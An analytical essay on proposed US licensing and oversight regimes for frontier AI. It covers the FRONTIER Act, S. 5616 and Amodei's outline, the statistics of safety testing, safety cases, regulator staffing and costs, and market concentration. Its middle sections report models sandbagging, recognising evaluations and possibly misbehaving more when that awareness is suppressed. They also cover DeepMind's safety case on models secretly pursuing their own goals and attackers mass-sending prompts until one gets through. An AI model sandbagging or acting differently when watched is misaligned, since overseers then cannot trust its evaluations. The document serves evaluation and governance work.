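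The verifier reports at least every six months to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The developer then has 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier has seven more days to say whether that response is adequate. The developer can release a model without waiting for any of these steps, but it must publish a report on the model's uses and risk assessments by the day of release.

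When a verifier refers an imminent catastrophic risk, as it must within 72 hours, the Secretary of Commerce can suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use. The steps are as follows:

1. The Secretary gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect at once and lasts up to 45 days.
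3. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, which the Secretary must hold and decide within 30 days.
4. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, and renew it by making a new finding each time.

If both sides use all their time, the Secretary has only five days after the hearing decision to issue a final order before the provisional order expires. A final order requires a provisional order still in force, and the Secretary can't issue another provisional order on the same facts. The Secretary who issued the order also decides the developer's hearing, and except on constitutional claims, the developer can't go to court until the order is final. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation can bring 10 years in prison.

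The definition of "imminent" is broader than the word's ordinary meaning. It covers a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, so the disaster itself doesn't have to be close. A Secretary could apply it to a model that would help with a nerve agent whenever somebody asked.

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The trial with 40 amateurs would be weak evidence of a catastrophe. The verifier could call the trial's small size a deficiency and recommend a bigger trial, but the model would probably stay on sale in the meantime. The FRONTIER Act therefore puts the burden of proof on the government more clearly than S. 5616 did. In return, the government could act at any point in a model's life, including during training, and on facts that emerged years after release.

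Two other clauses favor developers. The Under Secretary may raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower them. Neil Chilson had complained of a ratchet toward stricter rules in the Center's bill, whereas this clause lets the thresholds change only in the direction of looser rules. The FRONTIER Act would also override state laws on the same subjects. Rep. Trahan's office gave California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as examples. The clause appears broad enough to stop states from requiring outside approval of frontier models as protection against catastrophe, including through their own licenses.

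### Amodei's power to block training

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has moved toward a similar design. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted the government to be able to block or deter dangerous deployments. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to protect its lead. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill from the company. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that the draft set the same thresholds as the FRONTIER Act, $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries.

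*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further that November, with what Amodei called an early outline of legislation. It would require government agencies or licensed third parties to test frontier models for biological, cyber and other national security risks, and for loss of control. Under the main provision, quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), the government could block commercial releases and also "internal frontier training/deployments" that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wanted a well-defined administrative process for these decisions, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls."

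Unlike S. 5616, the outline would take testing away from the developer and cover training, internal use and loss of control. It still isn't clearly a license, because it makes testing mandatory but doesn't specify whether a developer has to wait for a passing result. The government may block a model that presents an unacceptable risk, so it would presumably have to show that the risk exists.

Officials would find it harder to justify blocking training than blocking release, because before a run starts the only evidence is the developer's own forecast. Under the Center's bill, an unconvincing forecast would have counted against the company. Under a power to block, officials would have to argue that a model which doesn't exist yet would be too dangerous. They would have a stronger case partway through the run if the model's scores rose far above the forecast. A power to block training would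 therefore probably work better for stopping runs already under way than for deciding who may start one.

Amodei's proposed "speed limit" avoids this difficulty. For a set period, a developer couldn't use a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. The government wouldn't need to prove that a particular model was dangerous, only that it was much more capable than the last one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. Amodei also wanted outside evaluators to have employee-like access, and rules to moderate how fast the whole industry advances.

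He argued that voluntary restraint isn't enough, because a single defecting company could put the public at risk. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation they passed.

### Banning a model outright

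Under all these proposals, a developer could still be allowed to release its model. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, would prohibit the most capable systems regardless of any test result or safety case.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a bill with two parts. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, and it would halt other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, which is an ordinary licensing requirement. The company with the inconclusive trial would have to wait out the pause whatever its results were, and then persuade the department. Amodei opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible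 and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

The penalties are up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, so the definition of superintelligence matters a great deal. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. It also includes systems that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The word "match" makes the first test much broader than the bill's title suggests. The leading models of late 2026 already equal or beat most people at a wide range of mental work, so a prosecutor could argue that the bill covers them.

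Disputes over evidence would continue under a ban, because somebody would still have to decide whether a system meets the definition. In a criminal trial, the prosecution would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that it does. A developer with a borderline model could fare better there than before a licensing panel, unless the new department had the power to classify models in advance and make developers prove that theirs fell outside the ban.

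## Could developers have produced the evidence?

A licensing agency, a private verifier and an official trying to block a release would all need evidence about the specific model they were judging. The proposals called for four kinds of evidence, usually in combination.

| Evidence | Who asked for it | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that safety programs exist | The Blumenthal–Hawley framework | The company has people and procedures for finding problems | Whether a particular model is safe |
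| Test results | S. 5616 and most other schemes | How the model behaved on the tasks testers gave it | Rare failures, untested abilities, behavior outside tests |
| Forecasts made before training | The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, *Certified Safe* | Whether the developer can predict the scores it measures | Whether the predicted model is safe |
| An argument that the whole system is safe | Gary Marcus, and *Certified Safe* for some requirements | Why the other evidence should be enough | Dangers its authors didn't think of |

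Proof of programs would have been the easiest to produce. A large AI company could probably have shown an auditor its testing team, risk policy and incident log in 2023. This is weak evidence about any particular model, but engineers in older industries take it seriously. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue that aircraft are safe because engineers reduce risk throughout development. Final tests, such as checking whether a propeller survives a bird strike, are only one part of the case.

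An accurate forecast can still be alarming. If a company correctly predicts that its model will score 60% on a virology test, the company understands its training process, but its model is also good at virology.

### What a clean test result shows

Suppose that a model gives a harmful answer with probability *p* each time testers try to get one, and that the tries are independent. The chance of getting no harmful answers in *n* tries is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers who get none can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* that makes this chance smaller than 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

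To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. One failure would raise that number to about 47,000.

| Clean tries | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures that rate allows in a billion tries |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 5.7 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The top row is the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful prompts. The bottom row comes from *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), which suggests proving most of a program's behavior mathematically and sampling only the rest. That seems hard to do for a chatbot, since "harmful" has no formal definition.

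The last column matters because test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while companies' models answer billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Suppose that one in a million of those queries is a serious request for help with a weapon. A billion queries a day would include 1,000 such requests, and a model that fails on 1 in 10,000 of them would help somebody about every ten days.

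A test that finds no harmful outputs is still useful evidence when the harm is common. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how far such a result should change a reviewer's mind. Suppose a reviewer thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. If 520 prompts produce no harmful output, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. The same result lowers it only to 44% if the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, and to 49% if they are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000.

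A bigger test helps up to a point. If no one can run more than 100,000 prompts, then for harms rarer than about 1 in 70,000, even a perfect score won't halve the odds that the model has the higher rate. For such harms, Kaur wants the field to look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks. Nobody has measured whether help with biological or nuclear weapons is that rare, but a regulator could hardly assume that it isn't.

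### Attackers don't send random prompts

This assumes that the tries are independent, which is doubtful in the laboratory and wrong outside it. If 30,000 test prompts are rewordings of the same 50 requests, a safeguard that blocks one version will probably block most of the others. In the worst case, testers learn about as much as they would from 50 independent tries, so a failure rate of 6% is still plausible.

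A failure rate measured in testing depends on the prompts used, and attackers search for other prompts that work. Even if an attacker only guessed at random, using a simple program to send 10,000 prompts to a model with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would give them a 63% chance of getting through at least once. They could then post the successful prompt online, where anyone could copy it and get through nearly every time until the company noticed.

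Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, found a partial way around the problem of scale. A model that usually refuses a question may still answer it if asked enough times. They estimated the probability of an answer for each question in a small test set about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, then extrapolated from the ten riskiest questions to predict the highest risks in a much larger set. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk.

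That is useful to a company deciding what to fix, but a regulator would have trouble basing a license on it. If a forecast of ten incidents is right to within a factor of ten, the actual number could be anywhere from one to a hundred. The method also assumes that users will ask the same sort of questions as the testers and won't learn from their failures.

Skilled red teams can produce more evidence with fewer attempts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team breaks unsafe models 90% of the time and safe ones 10% of the time. One failed attempt by that team provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary benchmark prompts that elicit no harm, when testing for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 attempts. If a team breaks safe and unsafe models equally often, its failures provide no evidence, however high its success rate. But this calculation requires knowing those percentages, and measuring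 them would require models that everyone already agrees are safe or unsafe.

### Abilities and aims

If testers can repeatedly get a model to design working malware, they have shown that it has the ability. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because the testers may have prompted the model poorly, run out of time or left out a tool that customers will have. The model may also have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Fine-tuning the model during testing, as *Certified Safe* proposed, reduces these doubts but can't remove them.

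Evidence about a model's aims is harder to get. A model that shares its developer's goals will behave well in a test, but so will a model that has other goals and expects that misbehaving would prevent its release. Because good behavior is equally likely from both, it can't show which kind of model is being tested, even over a million trials. Testers need situations in which the two models would act differently, and the untrustworthy one must not detect that it is being tested.

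Some models can apparently distinguish evaluations from real use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models using 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. In each pair, one prompt identified the speaker as a real user and the other as an AI evaluator. They recorded how each model's internal activity differed between the two, then tested whether the same difference separated real conversations from questions in a standard honesty test. Every model scored above 0.7 at its best layer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

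An AI judge read 3,000 responses from each model and found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of them. The internal signal correlated only weakly (below 0.19) with whether a response mentioned a test. An inspector who read only the transcripts would therefore learn little about which questions looked like tests to the model. However, a score of 0.7 is far from reliable recognition, and it may partly reflect differences in how test questions and ordinary chat are written.

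It is less clear how often this awareness changes models' behavior. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it less likely to write that it was being tested. The model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios meant to elicit misbehavior. By contrast, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study of open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing such remarks had at most small effects on the answers.

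Behavioral tests still have some value despite the mixed results, but an applicant could no longer assume that the findings carry over to ordinary use. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs had so often included statements that it was being tested. A licensing agency that required an independent assessment would presumably have denied that model a license if the developer bore the burden of proof.

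Models can also be inconsistent without any hidden motive. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, tested 18 models on 544 easy tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When models had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of each question, those five averaged 85.8%, and one of the others scored 18.6%.

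These numbers overstate everyday unreliability, because the researchers picked questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The test also didn't measure whether models refuse dangerous requests, but Jones and colleagues found that refusals vary from one try to the next too. A company that asked each dangerous question once could honestly report a much better result than one that asked it a hundred times, so an applicant for a license would need to state how many times testers asked each question and what counted as a pass.

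### Writing a safety case

No single test can show that a model is safe enough, so a safety case combines several pieces of evidence into one argument. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide it into four parts:

- the scope, which says exactly what system the case covers, who may use it and for how long the argument holds;
- the objectives, which define "safe enough," for example as a maximum yearly probability of a disaster;
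- the arguments, which break that goal into smaller claims;
- the evidence for each claim.

A safety case suits licensing well because its reader is supposed to assume that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. In some countries, regulators of nuclear plants, petrochemical sites and railways must already approve a safety case before they license an operator.

Suppose the company that tested its model on 40 amateurs submits a safety case. The regulator's limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that the model enables a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. The company makes four claims:

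1. About 100 people a year will seriously try to use the model for such an attack. The company bases this on intelligence estimates.
2. The model's refusals will stop 99 out of 100 of them, according to its red team.
3. Staff who monitor accounts will catch nine out of ten of the people who get past the refusals. The company tested this by planting fake attackers among its users.
4. Of the people who remain, the model's help will make the difference between failure and success for one in 1,000. For this the company relies on the amateur trial and on biologists' judgment.

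The expected number of attacks per year is 100 × 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000, which just meets the limit.

A good reviewer would first question the multiplication, which assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If attackers can get encoded requests past both the refusals and the monitoring, the monitoring adds no protection and the risk is ten times too high.

The fourth claim would be even harder to support. To rule out a gain of ten percentage points, the trial needed about 125 people in each group. The required group size grows with the square of the precision, so ruling out a gain of a tenth of a percentage point would take about 1.25 million people in each group. The company would need a different argument, such as that the model can't help with some steps in making the weapon, and the reviewer would have to decide whether to believe it.

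Real limits might be even stricter. As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues use a yearly probability below 1 in 10 million for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Confirming that by watching for accidents would take 30 million accident-free years. Any figure that small has to come from an argument, which is only as reliable as its least reliable estimate.

Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to avoid most of these difficulties by arguing that the model isn't capable of causing a disaster. The developer chooses some dangerous abilities, tests for them and leaves a margin for improvement after release. In their sketch, the margin covers a year of better prompting and tools, plus a substantial amount of retraining. In 2024 they thought it plausible that existing tests were good enough for the models of the time. So a developer could probably have written a reasonable application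 for a model like GPT-4, if the regulator accepted a judgment about its abilities and didn't demand a numerical estimate of risk.

Once a model has dangerous abilities, the developer needs another argument for its safety. The developer can claim that safeguards will stop the model from doing harm, that the model can be trusted, or that other trustworthy AI systems have checked it. Buhl and colleagues found no well-established methods for supporting any of these claims.

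### A published example

Google DeepMind has published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of its 2025 models, couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. The company says a model would need to be able to act as stealthily as the most skilled humans and understand its own situation to do so. DeepMind tested Gemini for both abilities and concluded that it didn't have them to the necessary degree.

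Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on DeepMind's safety case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) praised it for being unusually explicit but found problems with nearly every part. It didn't define severe harm. It also didn't say whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android and Gmail.

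They also doubted that a model needs great stealth to do severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software change at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Nobody at either company was hiding anything. These examples undermine the claim that ordinary oversight would stop anyone who isn't exceptionally good at deception, though they don't prove that Gemini could cause similar harm.

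The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked these abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the more important claim that it lacked them in real use. DeepMind hadn't shown that the model wasn't sandbagging. The company was also working to build some of the abilities that the argument required Gemini to lack, because a model that understands its situation is a better product.

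Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was unsafe and had little contact with DeepMind, so the company might have had answers to some of these points. It is also unclear whether DeepMind relied on the document when it decided to deploy Gemini. Still, the document was a careful attempt by one of the best-resourced developers, it came a year after most of the licensing proposals, and it covered only one type of risk. The reviewers thought its gaps reflected the state of the whole field. They also concluded that tests of a model's behavior can't on their own justify a decision with stakes this high, and that a developer should add evidence about its processes and organization. By that reasoning, the programs in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework are easier to defend alongside such tests than they would be alone.

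Feakins and colleagues complain more broadly that most AI safety cases amount to a claim that the developer looked for problems just before release and found none. A proper safety case begins with the first design decisions and continues until the system goes out of service. Otherwise it can become what safety engineers call "paper safety," a document that exists to get a signature.

Starting early would also suit a training license, since there is not yet a model to test. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an example written for a decision on whether to keep funding a coding agent. The example argues only that the developer could later make the case that the agent is safe, if it builds certain controls and the planned tests succeed. A regulator could ask for the same kind of argument before a training run and then hold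 the developer to the controls and tests it listed.

### What if nobody could have met the standard?

*Certified Safe* acknowledged that the necessary requirements and experiments were missing. Nearly two years later, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Khan reviewed OpenAI's proposal for a federal AI law and found that there were still no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or AI systems' ability to improve themselves. Methods were unsettled even for cyberattacks and for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

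Critics of licensing can make a strong argument from this. Developers can show that a weak model is safe because it is incapable of doing harm, but they can rely on this less as models become more capable, and there is no established way to show safety on other grounds. The models that most need approval would then have no way to get it, so a licensing law passed by Congress would in effect ban them. The regulator would refuse even those that are in fact safe, because it couldn't distinguish them from the dangerous ones, and the public would lose whatever they could have contributed to medicine or science. An agency under pressure to approve something might be even worse, since it would end up rewarding the companies that write the most persuasive documents.

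Buhl and colleagues reply that if nobody can make an adequate case for a sufficiently advanced system, nobody should deploy it. They think developers have to solve this problem before releasing dangerous systems, and that regulators can ask for safety cases in the meantime. They also find it hard to imagine a developer having good reasons for confidence but being unable to write them down.

That seems right for a model that testers have already seen help with a pathogen. If its developer can't explain why release would be safe, the lack of an established method for doing so is no reason to allow the release. The reply is much weaker for a model that needs a license only because its training used more than 10^26 FLOP. The regulator may have no specific reason to think such a model is dangerous, and would be refusing the license mainly because the tests are immature. Buhl and colleagues advised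 decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until the methods were more robust, and said regulators might want to wait until they could tell developers what they expected.

A regulator could have accepted an inability argument from most applicants and demanded a full safety case only once testers found a dangerous ability. This would have let it approve the models of 2023 and 2024 without committing it to approve their successors. But developers would have had a reason to hope that testers found nothing, so the regulator would have had to specify how thorough the testing must be.

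## Could a regulator be expert, independent and fast enough?

The proposals relied on officials, randomly drawn judges, outside experts or private firms to decide whether a developer's tests were thorough and its arguments convincing.

### Who would judge?

| Reviewer | Who appoints it | Who pays | What it may inspect | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent oversight body (Blumenthal–Hawley framework) | Left open | Left open | Applicants' safety programs, through audits | Left open |
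| Panel of three judges (Center for AI Policy, 2024) | The agency head fills the pool and a random draw picks the panel | The agency, which charges application fees | The application, with help from private experts | An appeals board, then the courts |
| Office in the Commerce Department (S. 5616) | The president, with Senate approval | Congress | Whatever it considers necessary for a review | The Secretary of Commerce |
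| Licensed private verifier (FRONTIER Act) | The developer, from firms the government has licensed | The developer | Unredacted records, at any time | The Secretary, who decides whether to act on a warning |

A reviewer needs independence from politicians as well as from companies. The Center's 2024 bill focused on independence from companies. It limited senior officials' investments and past jobs and, by Mowshowitz's account, allowed them only "reasonable compensation" after they left. The random draw would also make it hard for a company to befriend its judges in advance. But the president appoints the administrator, who chooses everyone in the pool. A president who wanted to favor one company or punish another could do much to achieve that through a single appointment.

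S. 5616 allows even more political discretion. A developer could appeal an unfavorable decision to the Secretary of Commerce, who could change it "as the Secretary considers appropriate" without finding an error. The bill requires the head of the office to have national security experience but not AI experience, and it adds no conflict-of-interest rules to ordinary federal ethics law. Political discretion became a practical concern in 2026, when the administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation.

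An expert board spreads power among more people. *Certified Safe* proposed that independent machine learning experts sit with agency officials on each model's certification board. Assembly committee amendments to California's SB 1047 would have placed the state's new Frontier Model Division under a Board of Frontier Models. The bill's June 2024 text reserved three of the board's five seats for people from the AI industry, academia and the open-source community. These members would have had knowledge that few state employees have, but the industry member would have been helping to supervise the industry. A board that reviews individual models needs stricter recusal rules than one that only sets general policy.

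Private verifiers could probably hire experts faster than a government office. Under the FRONTIER Act they could also subcontract specialized work while remaining responsible for all of it, so a firm good at computer security could bring in biologists, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). But verifiers would have very few customers. Khan counted roughly five frontier labs and suggested that government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch. A verifier that works for two of the five could lose half its income by upsetting one of them. The government could threaten to revoke the verifier's license, but officials would first have to notice that its work was poor.

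The choice of government agency matters. In June 2026 the White House put the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of evaluating frontier risks. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted the job to go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The NSA knows more about hacking than almost any civilian agency. But it also exploits software flaws, so it might want to use a model that finds them, and it could keep the reasons for its decisions secret. CAISI could explain its decisions more openly, but it had far less money.

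### What would the money buy?

The think tank IFP estimated what CAISI would need to carry out the tasks the administration gave it in 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimated the cost of an enlarged "CAISI+" with its own high-security computers.

| Body or proposal | Money |
|---|---|
| CAISI's operating budget, from IFP | $15 million |
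| What CAISI needs, according to IFP | $84 million |
| CAISI+, from the Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up |
| S. 5616's review office | $50 million, for no stated period |
| Great American AI Act draft, 2026 | $100 million a year for three years |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | £66 million a year |

S. 5616 would have authorized $50 million for CAISI, but a separate spending law would have had to provide the money. The bill's text doesn't make that amount annual. If Congress had provided it in full every year, CAISI's budget would have more than tripled.

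Under the bill, the office could hire up to 50 people outside civil service rules, with pay set freely by its head, in addition to ordinary civil servants and borrowed staff. In praising the bill, the Center for AI Policy described a "team of 50 technical experts," a figure that comes from this upper limit. The office's staff had to include experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. If 50 experts cost $400,000 each a year, including benefits, they would use up the $50 million in two and a half years, leaving nothing for other staff.

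The office could have managed on this budget because the developers would run the tests. If the five labs each released five covered models or major updates a year, and the office tested all 25 itself using 1,000 chips for 30 days on each, testing each model would cost $1.44 million at $2 per chip per hour. The total would be $36 million a year, nearly twice the cost of the 50 experts. Making developers test their own models saves most of that money, but the office would then have to trust that they had put enough effort into the tests.

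The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would have needed more people. The Center announced it with a summary and an explainer, but published a cost estimate only for its leaner 2025 version. By a rough calculation, if each of the 25 models needed four permits, the agency would receive 100 applications a year. If each application took 60 days, about 16 would be open at any time, with 49 seats for judges to fill. If a judge could handle two cases at once, the agency would need about 25 judges, plus the private experts who advise them.

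A federal agency could easily find 25 people, but they would need to understand how companies train frontier models without having close ties to any of those companies. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher who left OpenAI in early 2021 and joined CAISI's predecessor in April 2024, would barely have satisfied the bill's three-year restriction on senior officials from frontier labs. AI changes so quickly that a researcher who has been away from the labs for three years may not know how they now train models.

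OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint took nearly the opposite approach, recommending flexible hiring powers like those of the CHIPS program, which subsidizes American chip factories, and "temporary tours of duty" in government for AI researchers and engineers. This would bring in current knowledge quickly, but some of the people testing OpenAI's models would expect to return to AI companies. A reasonable compromise would let people on short tours design and run tests but reserve decisions about particular models for permanent staff.

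CAISI also lost Christiano and Chris Fall. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong essay, called the center "under-resourced and under-talented" after their departures. The essay noted that the FRONTIER Act never mentions CAISI and gives nearly all its responsibilities to a new Under Secretary. The earlier Great American AI Act draft would have authorized $100 million a year and special pay for technical experts. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping override of state laws made it harmful on balance.

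A federal override of state laws matters more if the regulator takes years to build. Khan warned that Congress could cancel state laws as soon as it passed a federal one, before the federal tests, definitions and auditors existed. The government would also need time to arrange clearances and data-sharing agreements before its weapons experts could use its extensive classified knowledge of biological and nuclear weapons to test a commercial model.

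### How long would a developer wait?

OpenAI released a flagship model about every ten weeks in the second half of 2026. GPT-5.6 was due in late June, when the government asked the company to stagger its release (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). GPT-6 Astra was out by September, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November. Official waits would compare with that pace as follows.

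| Process | Official wait | OpenAI release cycles in that time |
|---|---|---|
| One 60-day permit | 60 days | 0.9 |
| One review under S. 5616, including notice of the result | 95 days | 1.4 |
| Four 60-day permits, one after another | 240 days | 3.4 |
| S. 5616 review, second review and appeal in turn | 280 days | 4 |

The two longest waits look hopeless, but developers could shorten both.

Under the Center's bill, a company that hadn't substantially changed its cluster wouldn't need a new hardware permit. It could apply for the training permit while the chips were still in use for the previous model. It could apply for the weights permit at the same time, since most of that permit's criteria concern security and customers, though the panel would also have to judge from a forecast how dangerous the weights would be. The company would have to wait for the finished model only to apply for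 the deployment permit.

Heron's successor trains for three months. If final testing takes another month, then without a licensing law the company could release the model 120 days after training starts. With the law, it could release the model on day 180 if it got the early permits in advance and applied for deployment as soon as testing ended. The panel could shorten its final review by reading the plans for monitoring and shutdown during training. If it then needed only 30 days for the test results, the company could release the model on day 150. The delay would be one or two months instead of eight, provided that no panel asked for revisions.

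Once the office prohibits a model, S. 5616 lets the developer request a second review or appeal to the Secretary, and the bill does not bar doing both at once. Running them together would cut the longest wait from 280 days to 190. This would be awkward, because the Secretary would be judging the original evidence while the office looked at new material.

A long wait can also delay releases without making them less frequent. If a company finishes a model every 70 days and each spends 240 days in review, three or four models will be in review at once, but one will still come out every 70 days, eight months late. If all developers wait equally long, their ranking barely changes. Developers would worry more about being assigned a slower panel by chance, such as one that takes 120 days while a rival's takes 50, and about foreign competitors that don't need a permit.

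Delay can reduce safety as well as cost money. OpenAI's head of global affairs argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane 2026) that defenders of critical infrastructure need the best models quickly to stay ahead of attackers. A regulator could address much of this concern by approving early release to vetted defenders, which the Center's bill allowed and S. 5616 did not.

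None of these timetables would hold if the regulator were short of staff. Suppose it can complete 15 reviews a year and receives 25 models. Under a license, the backlog grows by ten models a year. After two years, 20 are waiting, and a new applicant can expect to wait about 16 months for its turn. If developers may instead release a model when a deadline passes, ten models a year go out without a completed review. Cutting the regulator's budget could therefore bring licensing close to a ban, while under a deadline rule it would make review partly voluntary.

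OpenAI's blueprint would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release, but it would give CAISI a deadline. If CAISI missed the deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could deploy "without penalty." Khan concluded that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to enforce it. The blueprint did propose making evaluations mandatory only once CAISI had enough expertise, which would reduce the problem at the start, but a later Congress could still cut CAISI's budget.

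To speed up its reviews, the FDA has since 1992 charged drug companies fees in return for target dates for its decisions. The fee for a new drug application with clinical data was about $4.3 million in the 2025 fiscal year. Charging the same fee for 25 AI models a year would raise nearly $108 million, more than the Institute for Progress thought the Center for AI Standards and Innovation needed. It would add 4.3% to the cost of a $100 million training run. A regulator that depends on applicants for most of its income might hesitate to anger them, but the government would receive the fee whatever the reviewers decided, whereas a private verifier has to worry about losing the client to a competitor.

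### Would licensing protect the biggest companies?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticized licensing within weeks of Altman's first testimony, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They argued that training costs would keep falling, so a license couldn't keep capable models away from people who ignored the law, but it would leave the legal market to a few firms. They saw this concentration as a safety problem too, because if thousands of products rely on the same model, one flaw can affect all of them. They preferred to strengthen defenses at the places attackers would target.

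Guha and colleagues (2024), based mostly at Stanford, raised related objections in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, which examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They doubted that the government had the technical capacity to run a licensing system and warned that licenses could entrench established companies. Open-source advocates made a more political argument in Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* (2023), which warned that rushing into the wrong regulation could concentrate power and hurt competition.

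A hypothetical example shows how licensing could favor established companies. If applying for permits costs $5 million per model in staff time and extra tests, it adds 5% to the cost of an established company's $100 million training run, but 25% to a challenger's $20 million run. Waiting for approval could cost the challenger even more. If it spends $2.5 million a month on salaries, an eight-month wait costs it $20 million, as much as the training run itself. The established company also has to pay salaries, but it can keep selling its last model.

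The usual reply is to exempt the challenger. S. 5616 would do so by setting its threshold at 10^26 operations, since a $20 million training run at 2024 prices would fall well below that. The Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill and the FRONTIER Act's verifier rule set spending or revenue thresholds in the billions. The Center's 2024 bill would protect the challenger much less. Its threshold of 10^24 operations corresponds to about $600,000 of computing at $2 per chip per hour, so the challenger would have to run monthly tests from the start and would need permits if its model came close to the frontier.

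Khan answered that even a narrow rule works as a "tollbooth" for a startup at the moment it enters the frontier tier. That is true, but a developer that has spent $1 billion on training can afford a $5 million application, which is 0.5% of its training bill. For a developer of that size, the wait for official approval and the regulator's discretion are bigger obstacles than the paperwork. A newcomer would have good reason to fear the 2024 bill's scores for reputation and past forecasts, however much it had spent.

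A higher threshold protects more small developers but is more likely to miss Brad Smith's academic with a cheap but dangerous model. A legislator who cares most about competition will want a threshold of $1 billion, while one who cares most about misuse will want to test small models as well. Light, free testing below the threshold might satisfy both, if the government had the staff to do it.

The other concessions help less than their sponsors suggest:

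- The two-page fast-track form is for specialized systems, so a startup building a general-purpose rival to ChatGPT couldn't use it.
- The Center's 2024 bill exempted research and open-source projects from application fees and promised support for small businesses. Mowshowitz thought that any fee big enough to matter would be outrageous anyway.
- Subsidies, which the July 2023 white paper proposed, could pay for a small developer's tests. They would have to cover its salaries too if the review took months.
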